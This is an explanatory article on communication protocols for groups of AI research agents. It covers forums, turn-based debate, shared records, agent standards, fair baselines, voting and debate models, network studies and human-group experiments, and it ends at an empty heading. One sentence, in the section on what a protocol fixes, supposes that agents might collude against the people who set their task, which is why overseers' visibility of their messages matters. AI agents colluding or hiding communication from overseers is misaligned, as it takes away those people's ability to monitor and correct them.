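# Structured communication protocols for groups of AI research agents

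## What a communication protocol fixes in a group of AI agents

A communication protocol for AI agents is the set of rules by which several AI programs working on the same problem exchange ideas, results and criticism. The rules fix who may write, to whom, when and in what form, and what the group keeps on record. Some developers leave nearly all of this open and let the agents talk like colleagues in a meeting. Others give them a forum, a debate in rounds or a shared document, each of which allows only certain actions. Researchers study which of these choices improve the work, and whether any of them produces better results than agents that don't communicate at all.

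An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop. It receives a task as text, writes a plan, uses a tool such as a web search or a program, reads the result and plans again. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A research agent reads papers, writes code, runs experiments and reports what it found. At each step, the model works from its context, which is the text it has before it at that moment. Each agent has its own context, which is limited in length.

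That limit is one reason to run several agents at once. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans a search and starts other agents, which explore different aspects of the question at the same time and summarize their findings for the lead. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also mentions that several agents can divide a large task into parts and verify results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, such a system uses about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments in which developers measure a model's work) as a chat. A group also loses information when its agents communicate, which Kim and colleagues call the coordination tax. A single agent has its whole history in one stream, whereas a group has to compress that history into messages.

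### One result, one seed

What gets left out depends largely on the protocol. In an invented example, five agents are trying to improve a script that trains a language model. Agent A changes the learning-rate schedule, and the error on held-out text falls from 3.30 to 3.27. But A has run the new script with only one random seed, the number that sets the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Changing the seed alone might shift the error by as much. A's result is worth checking, but the group may or may not treat it as unconfirmed.

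A protocol determines whether A may announce the result at all or only report it to a superior. It also determines who reads the result. If all four colleagues do, all four may build on the new schedule before anyone has rerun it. The same rule determines whether the people who set the task can see what the agents tell one another, which matters if agents ever collude against them. The protocol also sets when agents exchange messages, and an objection that arrives after the others have adopted the change takes more work to act on. It sets the format as well. In free text, A can write "the new schedule helps" without giving the number of seeds, while a form with a required field for that number makes A enter a 1. How long messages are kept determines whether an agent that joins tomorrow will find the doubt along with the claim. Finally, the protocol determines whether anyone can keep the change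 out of the common script until a second run is in.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses "organization" to mean the rule that determines which messages each agent writes and reads. In research, the rules on persistence and stopping deserve equal attention because the work continues long after any one exchange.

### Four arrangements

In a free-form simulation, the agents, or one model playing several roles, talk as a team with few rules on order, format or record. Suppose A mentions the lower error. B, in the role of a statistician, asks how many seeds A used, A answers "one", and C turns to the training data. B's doubt about the single seed is now in the middle of a long transcript. If the next stage of work starts from a summary of the meeting, the doubt will be lost unless the model that writes the summary includes it. But free-form conversation also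 lets an agent raise any point at any time, including objections that the designer of a form would not have foreseen.

The other three arrangements are fixed interfaces, which are channels where the designer has set the permitted actions in advance. A forum is a lasting public board where agents post and reply in threads whenever they choose. Suppose A posts the result, and an hour later B replies that one seed proves little. Anyone who opens the thread can see both the claim and the doubt. But if D reads only the headline and repeats the claim in a new thread without the doubt, E may count the two posts as two confirmations. This is an echo loop, in which agents repeat a claim from one source and treat the repetition as further evidence for it. A forum also doesn't require anyone to reply, so the doubt may never appear.

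Turn-based debate removes that last weakness. The agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a set number of rounds, and then a vote or a judge decides the outcome. When asked whether to adopt the schedule, A votes yes in the first round and B votes no because of the seed. The protocol then puts B's reason in every agent's context for the second round. However, the debate outputs only a verdict, and "adopt" alone doesn't record B's objection. The agents can also revise their opinions for many rounds without anyone training a model a second time, which leaves them with evidence from the same single run.

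A shared record is a document, log, library or blackboard that all agents read and write and that holds the state of the work. A enters the change, the error and the number of seeds, and B marks the entry as unconfirmed or adds a second run without addressing A. If the record holds only the current best script, A's version replaces the old one and B has nowhere to note the doubt. If any agent may edit any entry, another agent can delete B's mark. Designers can also restrict what goes in. The variants that He and colleagues tested include a board that accepts only facts and one that lets an agent post an analysis only after it has read every fact. The facts-only board would accept "One seed, error 3.27" but not "promising schedule".

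An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to the others and collects their results, and it can be added to any of these arrangements. Kim and colleagues call a group centralized if its messages pass through an orchestrator, decentralized if agents write to one another directly, and hybrid if they use both routes. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) describes in detail an orchestrator used in customer service. Whenever a message or report arrives, the orchestrator makes a planning call in which it updates two ledgers, one for the task and one for progress, and drafts either a reply to the customer or an assignment for a second agent that handles the database. That agent works until it reports or has made four tool calls, when the program forces a report. In the seed case, an orchestrator could order B to rerun the script at once. But it could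 also receive "error 3.27" from A without the seed count, and no other agent would be in a position to object.

Real systems mix these elements. In a laboratory, an orchestrator might assign experiments, agents might record the results in a shared log, and they might hold a short debate before any change to the main script. But the agents cannot settle by discussion whether the new script's gain came from the seed. They need a verifier, a program or procedure that scores a result without relying on their opinions. Here, the verifier would train with the old and new scripts on several fresh seeds and compare the averages.

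### Blackboards and message languages

Shared records are older than language models. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) described a program from Carnegie-Mellon University that correctly interpreted 90 percent of its spoken test sentences, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The program was made up of independent modules, called knowledge sources, that communicated only through a common database, called the blackboard. Each module consisted of a condition and an action. When one module wrote likely syllables on the blackboard, they met the condition of another module, which proposed words, and so on up to phrases.

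Hearsay-II had an explicit rule for most of what agent designers now have to decide. Every hypothesis on the blackboard had a credibility rating from 0 to 100, and one module recalculated ratings whenever another created or changed a hypothesis. A scheduler estimated the usefulness of each waiting action and ran the most promising first. A module named STOP ended the work once a complete sentence had a high enough rating or the program had exhausted its resources. A doubtful guess therefore appeared on the blackboard with a low rating, alongside competing guesses about the same stretch of sound. Agent A's result would have had a rating from the start, though a rating is only as good as the knowledge in the modules used to produce it.

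In the 1990s, researchers shifted their attention from the common board to the message. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) proposed a format in which each message opens with a performative, a word such as "ask-one" or "subscribe" that gives the message's purpose and the kind of reply the sender wants. Further fields name the receiver and the language of the content. The software that carries the message reads the content only to find where it begins and ends. Special agents called facilitators route the messages. For example, agent A can ask a facilitator to watch for news on some question. If agent B later reports an answer, the facilitator would pass it on whether the result came from one random seed or fifty.

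The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, followed with its Agent Communication Language. Its message standard (FIPA, 2002) lists thirteen fields, including a conversation identifier and a reply deadline, but requires only the performative. One optional field names the interaction protocol, the larger pattern of exchange to which the message belongs. FIPA recognised that well-formed messages do not organise a conversation by themselves, and advised developers that using the language without such a protocol would be "an extremely ambitious undertaking".

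The distinction still holds for the standards that language-model agents use today. The best known is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 so that agents from different makers could work together without access to each other's internal state. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the version its maintainers froze in March 2026 standardises four objects: a card that describes an agent and its address, a task, a message, and an artifact, which is the task's output. A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, so A2A offers a limited means of stopping work, but it has no rule about evidence. Agent A can return its script with the figure 3.27, and the task will count as completed. The group protocol, meaning the rules that organise the joint work, determines whether anyone then reruns the script. A group protocol such as a forum or a debate could run over A2A or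 over plain files on one machine.

A taxonomy from June 2026 makes the boundary visible. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, sorted nine open-source standards along five dimensions:

| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Counterparty | whether the agent connects to another agent, to a tool or data source, or to either |
| Payload | structured data, conversation, or both |
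| Interaction state | whether the standard keeps track of an exchange over several messages |
| Discovery mechanism | how an agent finds the other's address |
| Schema flexibility | one message format, a choice of several, or formats that the agents negotiate as they go |

All seven agent-to-agent standards keep track of an exchange and carry both text and structured data. Sander and colleagues considered and rejected two other dimensions that matter more for joint research, because a forum or a shared record has to settle both. They dropped the question of who may open an exchange, partly because developers could implement any of the standards so that either side can begin. They dropped persistent state because the standard does not determine what the connected agents end up storing.

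### The independent baseline

Five agents that communicate may well outperform one agent working alone, but this is little evidence that communication helps, because five agents also make five attempts. The fair comparison is with an independent baseline, in which the same number of agents work with the same budget but don't communicate. The experimenter then takes either the majority result, which suits questions with one short answer, or the best result, which is often the natural choice for research tasks if a verifier can identify it.

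He and colleagues turn this into three levels. They divide the number of tokens the group used by the average for a lone agent, which gives n, the number of independent agents that could run on the same number of tokens. A group reaches the first level if it beats a single agent, the second if it beats the majority vote of n agents, and the third if it beats pass@n, the chance that at least one of the n is right. If each agent independently solves a question with probability p, pass@n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 83 percent for five agents with p = 0.3. No method of choosing among independent answers can beat pass@n, so a group that does must have produced correct answers through what its members exchanged.

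*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) distinguishes six resources that could be matched when comparing agents with and without communication: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools and verifiers. Since no experiment can equalise all six, an experimenter has to declare in advance which ones to match. A gain can be credited to communication only if the baseline used at least as much of the matched resources. If a baseline that used no more did at least as well, that is enough to rule out a gain over the best use of the same budget without communication. Matching only the number of agents gives debate an unfair advantage, because debating agents also read one another's answers. If prompt and answer are equally long, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as twenty independent samples.

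The choice of baseline can reverse a finding. In one set of experiments that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined, a single run averaged 67.0 percent correct and a debate among five agents averaged 71.5, but a plain vote over five samples reached 74.7 and used less compute than the debate. Across the nine studies in the audit, a group beat a single pass in 123 paired comparisons, but in 53 of them it no longer led when the baseline used repeated samples. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also found that independent samples beat agent-based methods under fixed budgets. In most of these tasks, every agent sees the same question. In the seed case, only A knows how many runs are behind the number, and this difference could favour communication.

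Experiments are often the limiting resource for research agents. If five communicating agents share thirty training runs, the baseline is five agents that don't communicate but have the same model, the same verifier and thirty runs in total. Both groups should then rerun their best result on new seeds, because the lowest of thirty single-seed errors is partly due to luck.

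## What mathematical models of group search and judgement predict

Five agents that never communicate can do much better than one by voting, because the vote cancels some of their mistakes. Suppose each agent is right on 70 percent of yes-or-no questions and the agents err independently. The chance that at least three of the five are right is 10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵, or about 84 percent. For nine agents, the chance that a majority is right is 90 percent. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it covers majority votes between two options and assumes that the voters are competent and independent. Competence means each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of the five agents were right 40 percent of the time, the vote would be right only 32 percent of the time.

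Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) proved in *Debate or Vote* that the vote of a large enough group of independent agents almost always finds the right answer if each agent is more likely to give that answer than any other. With more than two options, an agent can meet this condition while being right less than half the time, for example if it is right 40 percent of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20 percent of the time. The theorem describes what happens as groups grow, so it is of little use for small groups. If n agents are each right with probability p > ½, a companion bound guarantees that their vote is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For five agents that are each right 70 percent of the time, the bound is 33 percent, far below the true rate of 84 percent.

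### Shared errors

Independence is the harder premise to satisfy. Suppose n agents each estimate how much a new training script helps. Each estimate has variance s², and any two have correlation r. The variance of their sum is ns² + n(n − 1)rs², so the variance of their average is s²(r + (1 − r)/n). For nine agents, this is 0.11s² if r = 0 and 0.56s² if r = 0.5. Adding agents shrinks only the (1 − r)/n term, so the variance never falls below rs². *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies the same formula to the share of agents that answer correctly.

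A group of n agents with pairwise correlation r is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent agents. When r = 0.5, nine agents are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth just under 2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives such a ceiling for panels of language models that grade answers.

Copies of one language model resemble the correlated case because they share weights and training data, and often have nearly the same prompt. Random sampling makes their answers differ where the model is unsure, but it doesn't remove a misconception they share. For example, a model might be right 95 percent of the time on two thirds of the questions and 20 percent of the time on the rest, where it has learned something false. Its average accuracy is 70 percent, the same as before. But a majority vote among five copies is right on only about 69 percent of questions, because voting raises accuracy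 on the first group of questions and lowers it on the rest.

Different language models can share errors too. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-member panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. How much shared errors reduce accuracy depends on the form of the dependence as well as on r. In the model that *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses, a hidden score determines whether each language model errs, and part of that score is common to all of them. If the common part makes up half of the score's variance and each language model is right 70 percent of the time, even an unlimited number of voters will be right only 77 percent of the time. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead uses a normal approximation based on the effective number of voters, which gives about 72 percent for nine agents with r = 0.5. That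 approximation is crude for so few effective voters (it gives a lone agent 67 percent instead of 70). In both calculations, though, shared errors remove most of the gain from 70 to 90 percent that nine independent voters would achieve.

Shared evidence can also cause agents' errors to be correlated. If nine agents judge agent A's learning-rate schedule from A's single run, the luck of that one seed affects all nine estimates, and averaging cannot remove it.

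### Why debate may leave beliefs where they were

Debate could improve on a vote if agents with the right answer persuaded the others more often than the reverse. Choi and colleagues modelled debate in which agents with the right answer have no such advantage. Each agent holds a positive number for every possible answer, and the larger the number, the more likely the agent is to give that answer. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with those numbers as parameters, then uses the probabilities to draw an answer.) After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's number for each time that answer appears among the answers it can see, including its own.

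Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on the wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.7. On average, 3.5 of the five answers in the first round are right. Each agent adds the five answers to its weights, which become 10.5 and 4.5 on average, and 10.5/15 is again 0.7. In any one debate, chance can raise or lower this probability. Five right answers raise it to 12/15, or 0.8, and two right answers lower it to 0.6. But the average over all possible debates stays at 0.7 in every round. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Since talking doesn't make any agent more accurate on average, the group's whole advantage over a single agent comes from the vote.

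The theorem is about each agent's belief, so the group's vote can still get slightly worse after debate. In the example, five agents are right 83.7 percent of the time if they vote before any debate, and 82.6 percent if they vote again after one round, because all five have updated on the same answers and are more likely to be wrong at the same time.

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it can see, itself included. This holds if identical agents all read one another, if no agent reads any other, or if the group splits into separate cliques of identical agents. It can fail in sparser networks. Choi and colleagues give the example of four agents in a ring, each of which sees only its two neighbours. All start with a belief of 1/2 in the right answer, and only agent 1 answers correctly. After the update, agents 1, 2 and 4 hold a belief of 2/5 in the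 right answer, while agent 3, which didn't see agent 1's answer, holds 1/5.

However, debate doesn't necessarily help when this condition fails. In the next round of the ring, agent 3's expected belief rises to 0.25 and those of agents 2 and 4 fall to 0.375, but the average over the four agents stays at 0.35.

### What would give debate a direction

The model's prediction depends mainly on its update rule, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If the five agents could partly check what they read, and therefore counted every right answer twice, their expected belief would rise from 0.70 to 0.75 in one round. Choi and colleagues consider an extreme version, in which an agent that has once given the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. Nobody can build this, since the program would need to know the answer in advance, but it shows that improvement has to come from giving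 right answers an advantage over wrong ones.

Later papers add more realistic sources of drift to the same model. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) weights each answer by the agent's stated confidence and proves that expected belief in the correct answer rises if agents tend to be more confident when they are right. Agents that are most confident when wrong would pull the group the other way. In the same paper, variety alone in the first answers raises the chance of success at the start, but the later rounds still leave expected belief unchanged. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds each agent's private critique of the arguments it has read. If training makes that critique favour the truth, belief drifts upwards even though the neighbours' influence still cancels out.

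Hu and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem under which debate can beat the first-round vote. In their account, agents use one another's answers to infer a hidden concept behind the question. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes this account as complementary to that of Choi and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. This seems right, because the two theorems start from different assumptions about what agents can learn from one another's answers. Which assumptions fit a given group of agents has to be tested by experiment. *When Debate Helps* (2026) therefore treats the martingale as a null hypothesis, and reports that one small language model stayed close to it while a newer one gained from debate.

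The model's most important omission for research is private evidence. It treats each message as a vote for an answer. When A posts "adopt the schedule", each reader adds one to its count for "adopt". If A posts "error 3.27, one seed", readers learn a fact that changes how they should weigh every vote based on that run, but the model can't represent that fact. We can therefore infer little from its neutrality result about groups whose members have read different papers or run different experiments. The model fits best when all agents have the same question and no way to check their answers, as in many benchmarks used to test debate.

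### Order and position

Choi and colleagues studied agents that all answer at once. If agents speak in turn, the group can lose evidence even when every agent is perfectly rational. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and then announces which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth, you have drawn two blue and one red, and the three people before you have all said "red". The first speaker must have drawn at least two reds, so your marbles and theirs together are either tied or favour red. You say "red" as well. But the third speaker would have said "red" after almost any draw, so you learned almost nothing from that announcement, and the fifth person learns just as little from yours. Economists call this an information cascade. It can lead the group to settle on the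 wrong colour even when all its marbles, counted together, favour the right one.

A protocol can avoid the cascade by collecting every agent's answer before showing any of them, as the first round of a debate does, or by having agents post their evidence rather than their conclusions. For research agents, that evidence would be the runs and the seed counts.

Position has a similar effect when agents repeatedly average their opinions with those of the agents they can see. Zollman notes that such agents count the same opinion several times and give too much weight to whoever has the most connections. If an orchestrator and four agents who see only the orchestrator average until they agree, the orchestrator's first opinion makes up 5/13 (38 percent) of the consensus, compared with 20 percent if all five counted equally. This is harmless if the orchestrator is the best judge in the group. If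 all five are equally reliable, a ring or a network in which everyone reads everyone gives a more accurate result.

### Slow communication and wide search

The models so far describe agents judging answers they already have. Research agents also have to decide what to try next, and what they hear from each other changes where they search.

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) models group problem-solving as a search over a landscape. Each point is a possible solution, and its height is the quality of that solution. On a smooth landscape with one hill, an agent that keeps taking small upward steps reaches the top. On a rugged landscape with many hills, the same method leaves the agent on whichever hill it happened to climb, which may not be the highest. An agent in the model copies a better solution when it can see one, and otherwise tries a small change to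 its own.

Lazer and Friedman found that on complex problems, a network that spread information efficiently gave better results early and worse results in the long run. Suppose agent A's script has the lowest error today, while agent E is working on a different architecture that is worse now but would have a lower error than A's after ten more changes. If everybody sees A's result at once, E copies A's script, and five agents end up refining the same one. If E learns of A's result later, E's architecture may already be better.

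The disadvantage of dense networks comes from copying. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) also models collaboration, in which agents combine their perspectives to reach solutions they could not have found otherwise. Sparse networks did better when agents mostly copied, and dense networks did better when they mostly collaborated. Well-connected groups got the benefits of both copying and collaborating if they collaborated first and copied later. The same forum might therefore help or harm a search, depending on whether agents read posts for ideas to combine or for the current best script.

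Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, reached a similar conclusion with a different model, taken from the economists Bala and Goyal. Scientists choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Only work on the new treatment produces evidence about it. This kind of choice is called a bandit problem.

In Zollman's worked example, four researchers start with probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better. The last two, C and D, test it because their probabilities are above 0.5. The treatment is better, but both experiments come out slightly against it, each with a result that has probability 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. The chance of both experiments coming out this way is 16 percent. If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to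 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All are now below 0.5, so nobody tests the treatment again, and the group never learns that it is better. If D had seen only D's own result, D's probability would have been 0.56, and D would have run another experiment.

Zollman then simulated whole groups, with 10,000 runs for each network. A cycle, in which each scientist sees only two neighbours' results, found the better treatment more often than a complete network, in which everyone sees all results, but took longer. Among all networks of six scientists, the share of possible links that were present predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links did better. Four of the five most reliable networks still connected every scientist to the rest, directly or through others, but removing any link would have split the group. The result therefore supports limited communication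 rather than none.

### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman wrote that the networks ranked in the same order whatever the difference in payoff between the treatments. In a reply, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor repeated the simulations over a much wider range of settings and disagreed. Zollman had set the treatments' success rates at 50 and 50.1 percent. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51 percent of the time, and to zero at 52.5 percent. The advantage also shrank in larger groups and when scientists gathered more data before reporting.

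The cycle was slightly more reliable but much slower. In a group of 100 choosing between treatments with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501, the cycle found the better treatment in every run and the complete network in 99.12 percent of runs, but the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network 20. Rosenstock and colleagues never found the complete network to be the more reliable one in this model, so they dispute the size and range of the effect. In a 2025 survey, Zollman cites their paper in accepting that diversity matters when a problem is difficult but has little value when it is easy.

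A rough calculation shows how small a difference must be, relative to noise, for hiding results to help. In 1,000 trials, chance moves the observed success rate by about 1.6 percentage points. Zollman's original difference of 0.1 points is one sixteenth of that noise. At 51 percent, where the cycle's advantage has almost gone, the difference is still only about 0.6 times the noise. Agent A's improvement was about as large as the noise from the seed. By this comparison, ten agents that each do one run per round would gain almost nothing from hiding results from one another. Hiding results might help them if they were looking for improvements a tenth as large.

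Even then, there are better remedies for a shortage of data than withholding some of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest agents that keep exploring an option after it has disappointed, or a minimum amount of evidence before anyone accepts or rejects a theory. In related simulations by Kummerfeld and Zollman, the complete network did better than the cycle once agents explored enough on their own. People may explore too little because exploring sets back the explorer but benefits the whole group. An orchestrator can assign one agent to the second-best script, and a shared record can require results from five seeds before the schedule is marked as rejected. Either rule preserves exploration while letting everyone see every result.

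### The cost of reading

Communication also uses computing that could have gone to more attempts. If each of n agents reads a post of m tokens from every other agent, they read n(n − 1)m tokens per round. With 500-token posts, nine agents read 36,000 tokens and eighteen read 153,000, more than four times as many. The debate prompt that Choi and colleagues used also includes the agent's own last answer, which raises the total to n²m, or 40,500 tokens for nine agents. If agents reread every earlier round each time, they read six times as many tokens over three rounds as in the first round alone.

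Fixed interfaces can sharply reduce how much agents read. In a ring, where each agent reads two posts, the nine agents read 9,000 tokens per round. The total is also 9,000 if an orchestrator reads all nine posts and sends everyone a 500-token summary, but then every agent misses whatever the summary leaves out. On a forum, if each agent scans eight headlines of 20 tokens each and opens two posts, the total is 10,440. This saving is useful only if agents can pick the right posts from the headlines.

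Whether reading is worth the full 36,000 tokens depends on how correlated the agents' errors are. If one independent attempt takes 4,000 tokens, the same tokens would allow nine more attempts. If errors are independent and each agent is right 70 percent of the time, going from nine voters to eighteen raises accuracy from 90 to 96 percent, with ties broken by a coin toss. Communication would have to raise accuracy by at least as much. But if r = 0.5, the extra nine agents raise the effective number of voters only from 1.8 to 1.9. Because copies of one language model tend to make correlated errors, communication between them needs to improve accuracy only slightly to do better than adding voters, provided that they have something to tell one another besides their votes.

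### Predictions to test

When copies of an agent debate the same question and cannot check their answers, the debate should do no better than a vote on their first answers. More rounds should increase agreement but not accuracy. A clear gain over the vote would mean that the agents can tell good arguments from bad ones, contrary to the equal weights in Choi and colleagues' model. Gains should be easier to find when agents hold different facts or can run a test, and larger when messages contain the evidence rather than only a verdict. Adding copies should stop helping after a handful, while adding agents that make different errors should help for longer.

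In group search, groups that share their best result at once should do better early on. On rugged or noisy problems, groups that share more slowly should eventually find better solutions, while on easy problems they should just take longer to reach the same result. An experiment that stops after a few rounds could therefore favour the wrong protocol. If fast sharing does worse because agents copy each other too early, a group that shares everything but keeps some agents on other lines of work should do at least as well as one that shares slowly. Protocols in which everyone reads everything should do worse relative to others as groups grow, unless the additional posts contain evidence that the readers lack.

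## What experiments with human groups found

Judging by the models, talking helps most when group members hold different facts. Psychologists test this with a task called a hidden profile, in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Other students had rated each candidate's 16 attributes in advance, and Candidate A had twice as many positive attributes as B or C.

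In some groups, every member read all the attributes. In others, each member read only ten per candidate, and Stasser and Titus chose the ten so that A looked worse than B:

| What a member read | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 8 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 8 neutral, 4 negative |
| One member's share | 2 positive, 4 neutral, 4 negative | 4 positive, 5 neutral, 1 negative | 1 positive, 8 neutral, 1 negative |

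Each member knew two positive facts about A that no other member knew, so the four together still knew all eight. The instructions warned everyone that the others might have different information.

Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83 percent chose A. Of the 21 groups that received the shares in the table, 24 percent chose A and 71 percent chose B. Discussion strengthened the wrong preference, raising the share of members who favoured B from 61 to 75 percent. Stasser and Titus had hoped that disagreement would bring out more facts, so in another 17 groups they split members' initial preferences between B and C. Only 12 percent of those groups chose A. All seven groups that chose A despite the split information happened to include at least two members who had favoured it from the start.

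Stasser and Titus offer two reasons why free discussion can fail. People argue for what they already prefer, and a fact that four people know has four chances of coming up. If each person independently mentions a fact they know with probability 0.3, a fact that one person knows comes up 30 percent of the time, and a fact that four people know comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The experiment can't separate the two reasons. It also varied who knew what but had every group discuss freely, so it didn't test whether a fixed interface would have done better.

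In a later study, *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of their discussion on facts that everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how many of the other facts they discussed. This suggests that a better interface would have to get agents to share facts that not everyone knows, rather than just talk more. A form with a required field for the number of seeds does this, because only agent A knows that number.

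### Waiting for a turn

Free discussion can also reduce the number of ideas a group produces when nobody holds special information. In the 1950s the advertising executive Alex Osborn claimed that people think up twice as many ideas in a brainstorming group as alone. Psychologists tested the claim by comparing these groups with an independent baseline called a nominal group, in which several people work alone and the experimenter pools their ideas and removes duplicates. Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, counted 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with pairs, found no difference.

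Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments to find out why. They first suspected free riding, since people may make less effort when nobody can tell whose ideas are whose. Telling people that the experimenters would assess them individually raised output, but real groups of four still produced 32 ideas on average, against 84 for nominal groups. The ideas were about equally good on average, so the nominal groups also had more good ones (13 against 3). They also tested fear of judgement, which reduced the output of people working alone but did not explain the gap between real and nominal groups.

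The last experiment isolated the effect of the rule that only one person speaks at a time. Sixty psychology students, in sets of four, had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment. Sets that talked face to face produced 56 different ideas on average. In other sets, the students sat in separate rooms, where a panel of lights showed who was speaking. Sets whose members could speak only when no other light was on averaged 38 ideas if they heard one another through earphones and 46 if they didn't. When Diehl and Stroebe told students to ignore the lights, the average was 103, about the same as the 106 from sets whose members worked alone.

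Each of the five conditions had only three sets of students, but the difference between waiting and not waiting is far too large to be likely due to chance. Speaking time wasn't scarce, since talk filled only 73 percent of the face-to-face sessions. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people can hold only a few ideas in mind, so they stop developing new ones while they wait to speak. The remedy is a channel where everyone can write at once, such as a forum.

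### Seeing other people's estimates

A protocol also determines whether members see one another's answers before they settle on their own answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, studied this with 144 students in Zurich, in twelve groups of twelve. Each student gave five estimates of each of six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, and earned money for coming close to the truth. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or no information about the others' answers, depending on the question.

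When students saw others' answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. Anyone who consulted such a group might mistake its confident agreement for strong evidence.

In *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker (2018) reports a larger experiment, carried out with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, that had a more favourable result. The 1,360 participants estimated quantities shown in pictures, such as the number of sweets in a jar. Most of them belonged to networks of 40 people. These participants first answered alone, then twice saw their neighbours' average answer and revised their own. In the 13 decentralised networks, where everyone had the same number of neighbours, the spread of answers fell by 43 percent, but the error of the group's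 mean also fell by 10 percent and that of its median by 12 percent. In control groups, who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, neither the mean nor the median improved.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a loss of diversity does no harm by itself. The squared error of a group's average always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 90 and 120. Their average is 90, so its squared error is 100, which equals their average squared error of 700 minus their variance of 600. If everyone moves halfway towards the average, the guesses become 75, 90 and 105. The variance falls to 150 and the average squared error to 250, so the members are more accurate on average and the group's squared error is still 100. According to Becker, Farrell's (2011) reanalysis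 of the Zurich data confirmed that individual error had fallen there too.

For the group's average to improve, people further from the truth have to move more. If only the person who guessed 60 moves, and adopts the average of 90, the guesses become 90, 90 and 120, and their average is exactly 100. This is roughly what happened in Becker's networks. People with more accurate first answers revised them less, even after Becker allowed for how far each person had been from the neighbours' average. Right answers therefore had the advantage they lack in the debate model of Choi and colleagues.

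The remaining dispute is over a gain of about 10 percent. Becker's simulations indicate that Lorenz and colleagues had too few groups (twelve groups of twelve) to detect it reliably, and they did see a slight fall in collective error. They also scored their groups by the geometric mean, because participants often guessed the wrong order of magnitude, whereas Becker used the ordinary mean and the median. For Switzerland's population density, the true figure was 184 people per square kilometre, the ordinary mean of all first guesses was 2,644, and the geometric mean was 132.

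Becker also tested centralised networks, in which one randomly chosen person had far more neighbours than anyone else. Groups in these networks did not reliably become more accurate. The error of the mean fell by 43 percent when the central person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

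Decentralised networks aren't better in every case. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. Decentralised influence gave smaller errors when first estimates were spread evenly around a centre, but centralised influence did better when a few estimates were enormous. If nine people guess 100 and one guesses 5,000, the mean is 590, and a randomly chosen central person will probably pull the group towards 100. But a protocol that takes the median gets 100 without any discussion, so outliers alone are a weak reason to put one agent at the centre.

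Participants in all these tasks estimated a number. Becker warns that the results may differ for yes-or-no beliefs, because confidence seems to correlate with accuracy on such questions only when the majority is already right. A group debating whether to adopt a training script is answering a yes-or-no question, and it might do better to estimate the size of the improvement.

### Searching for better solutions

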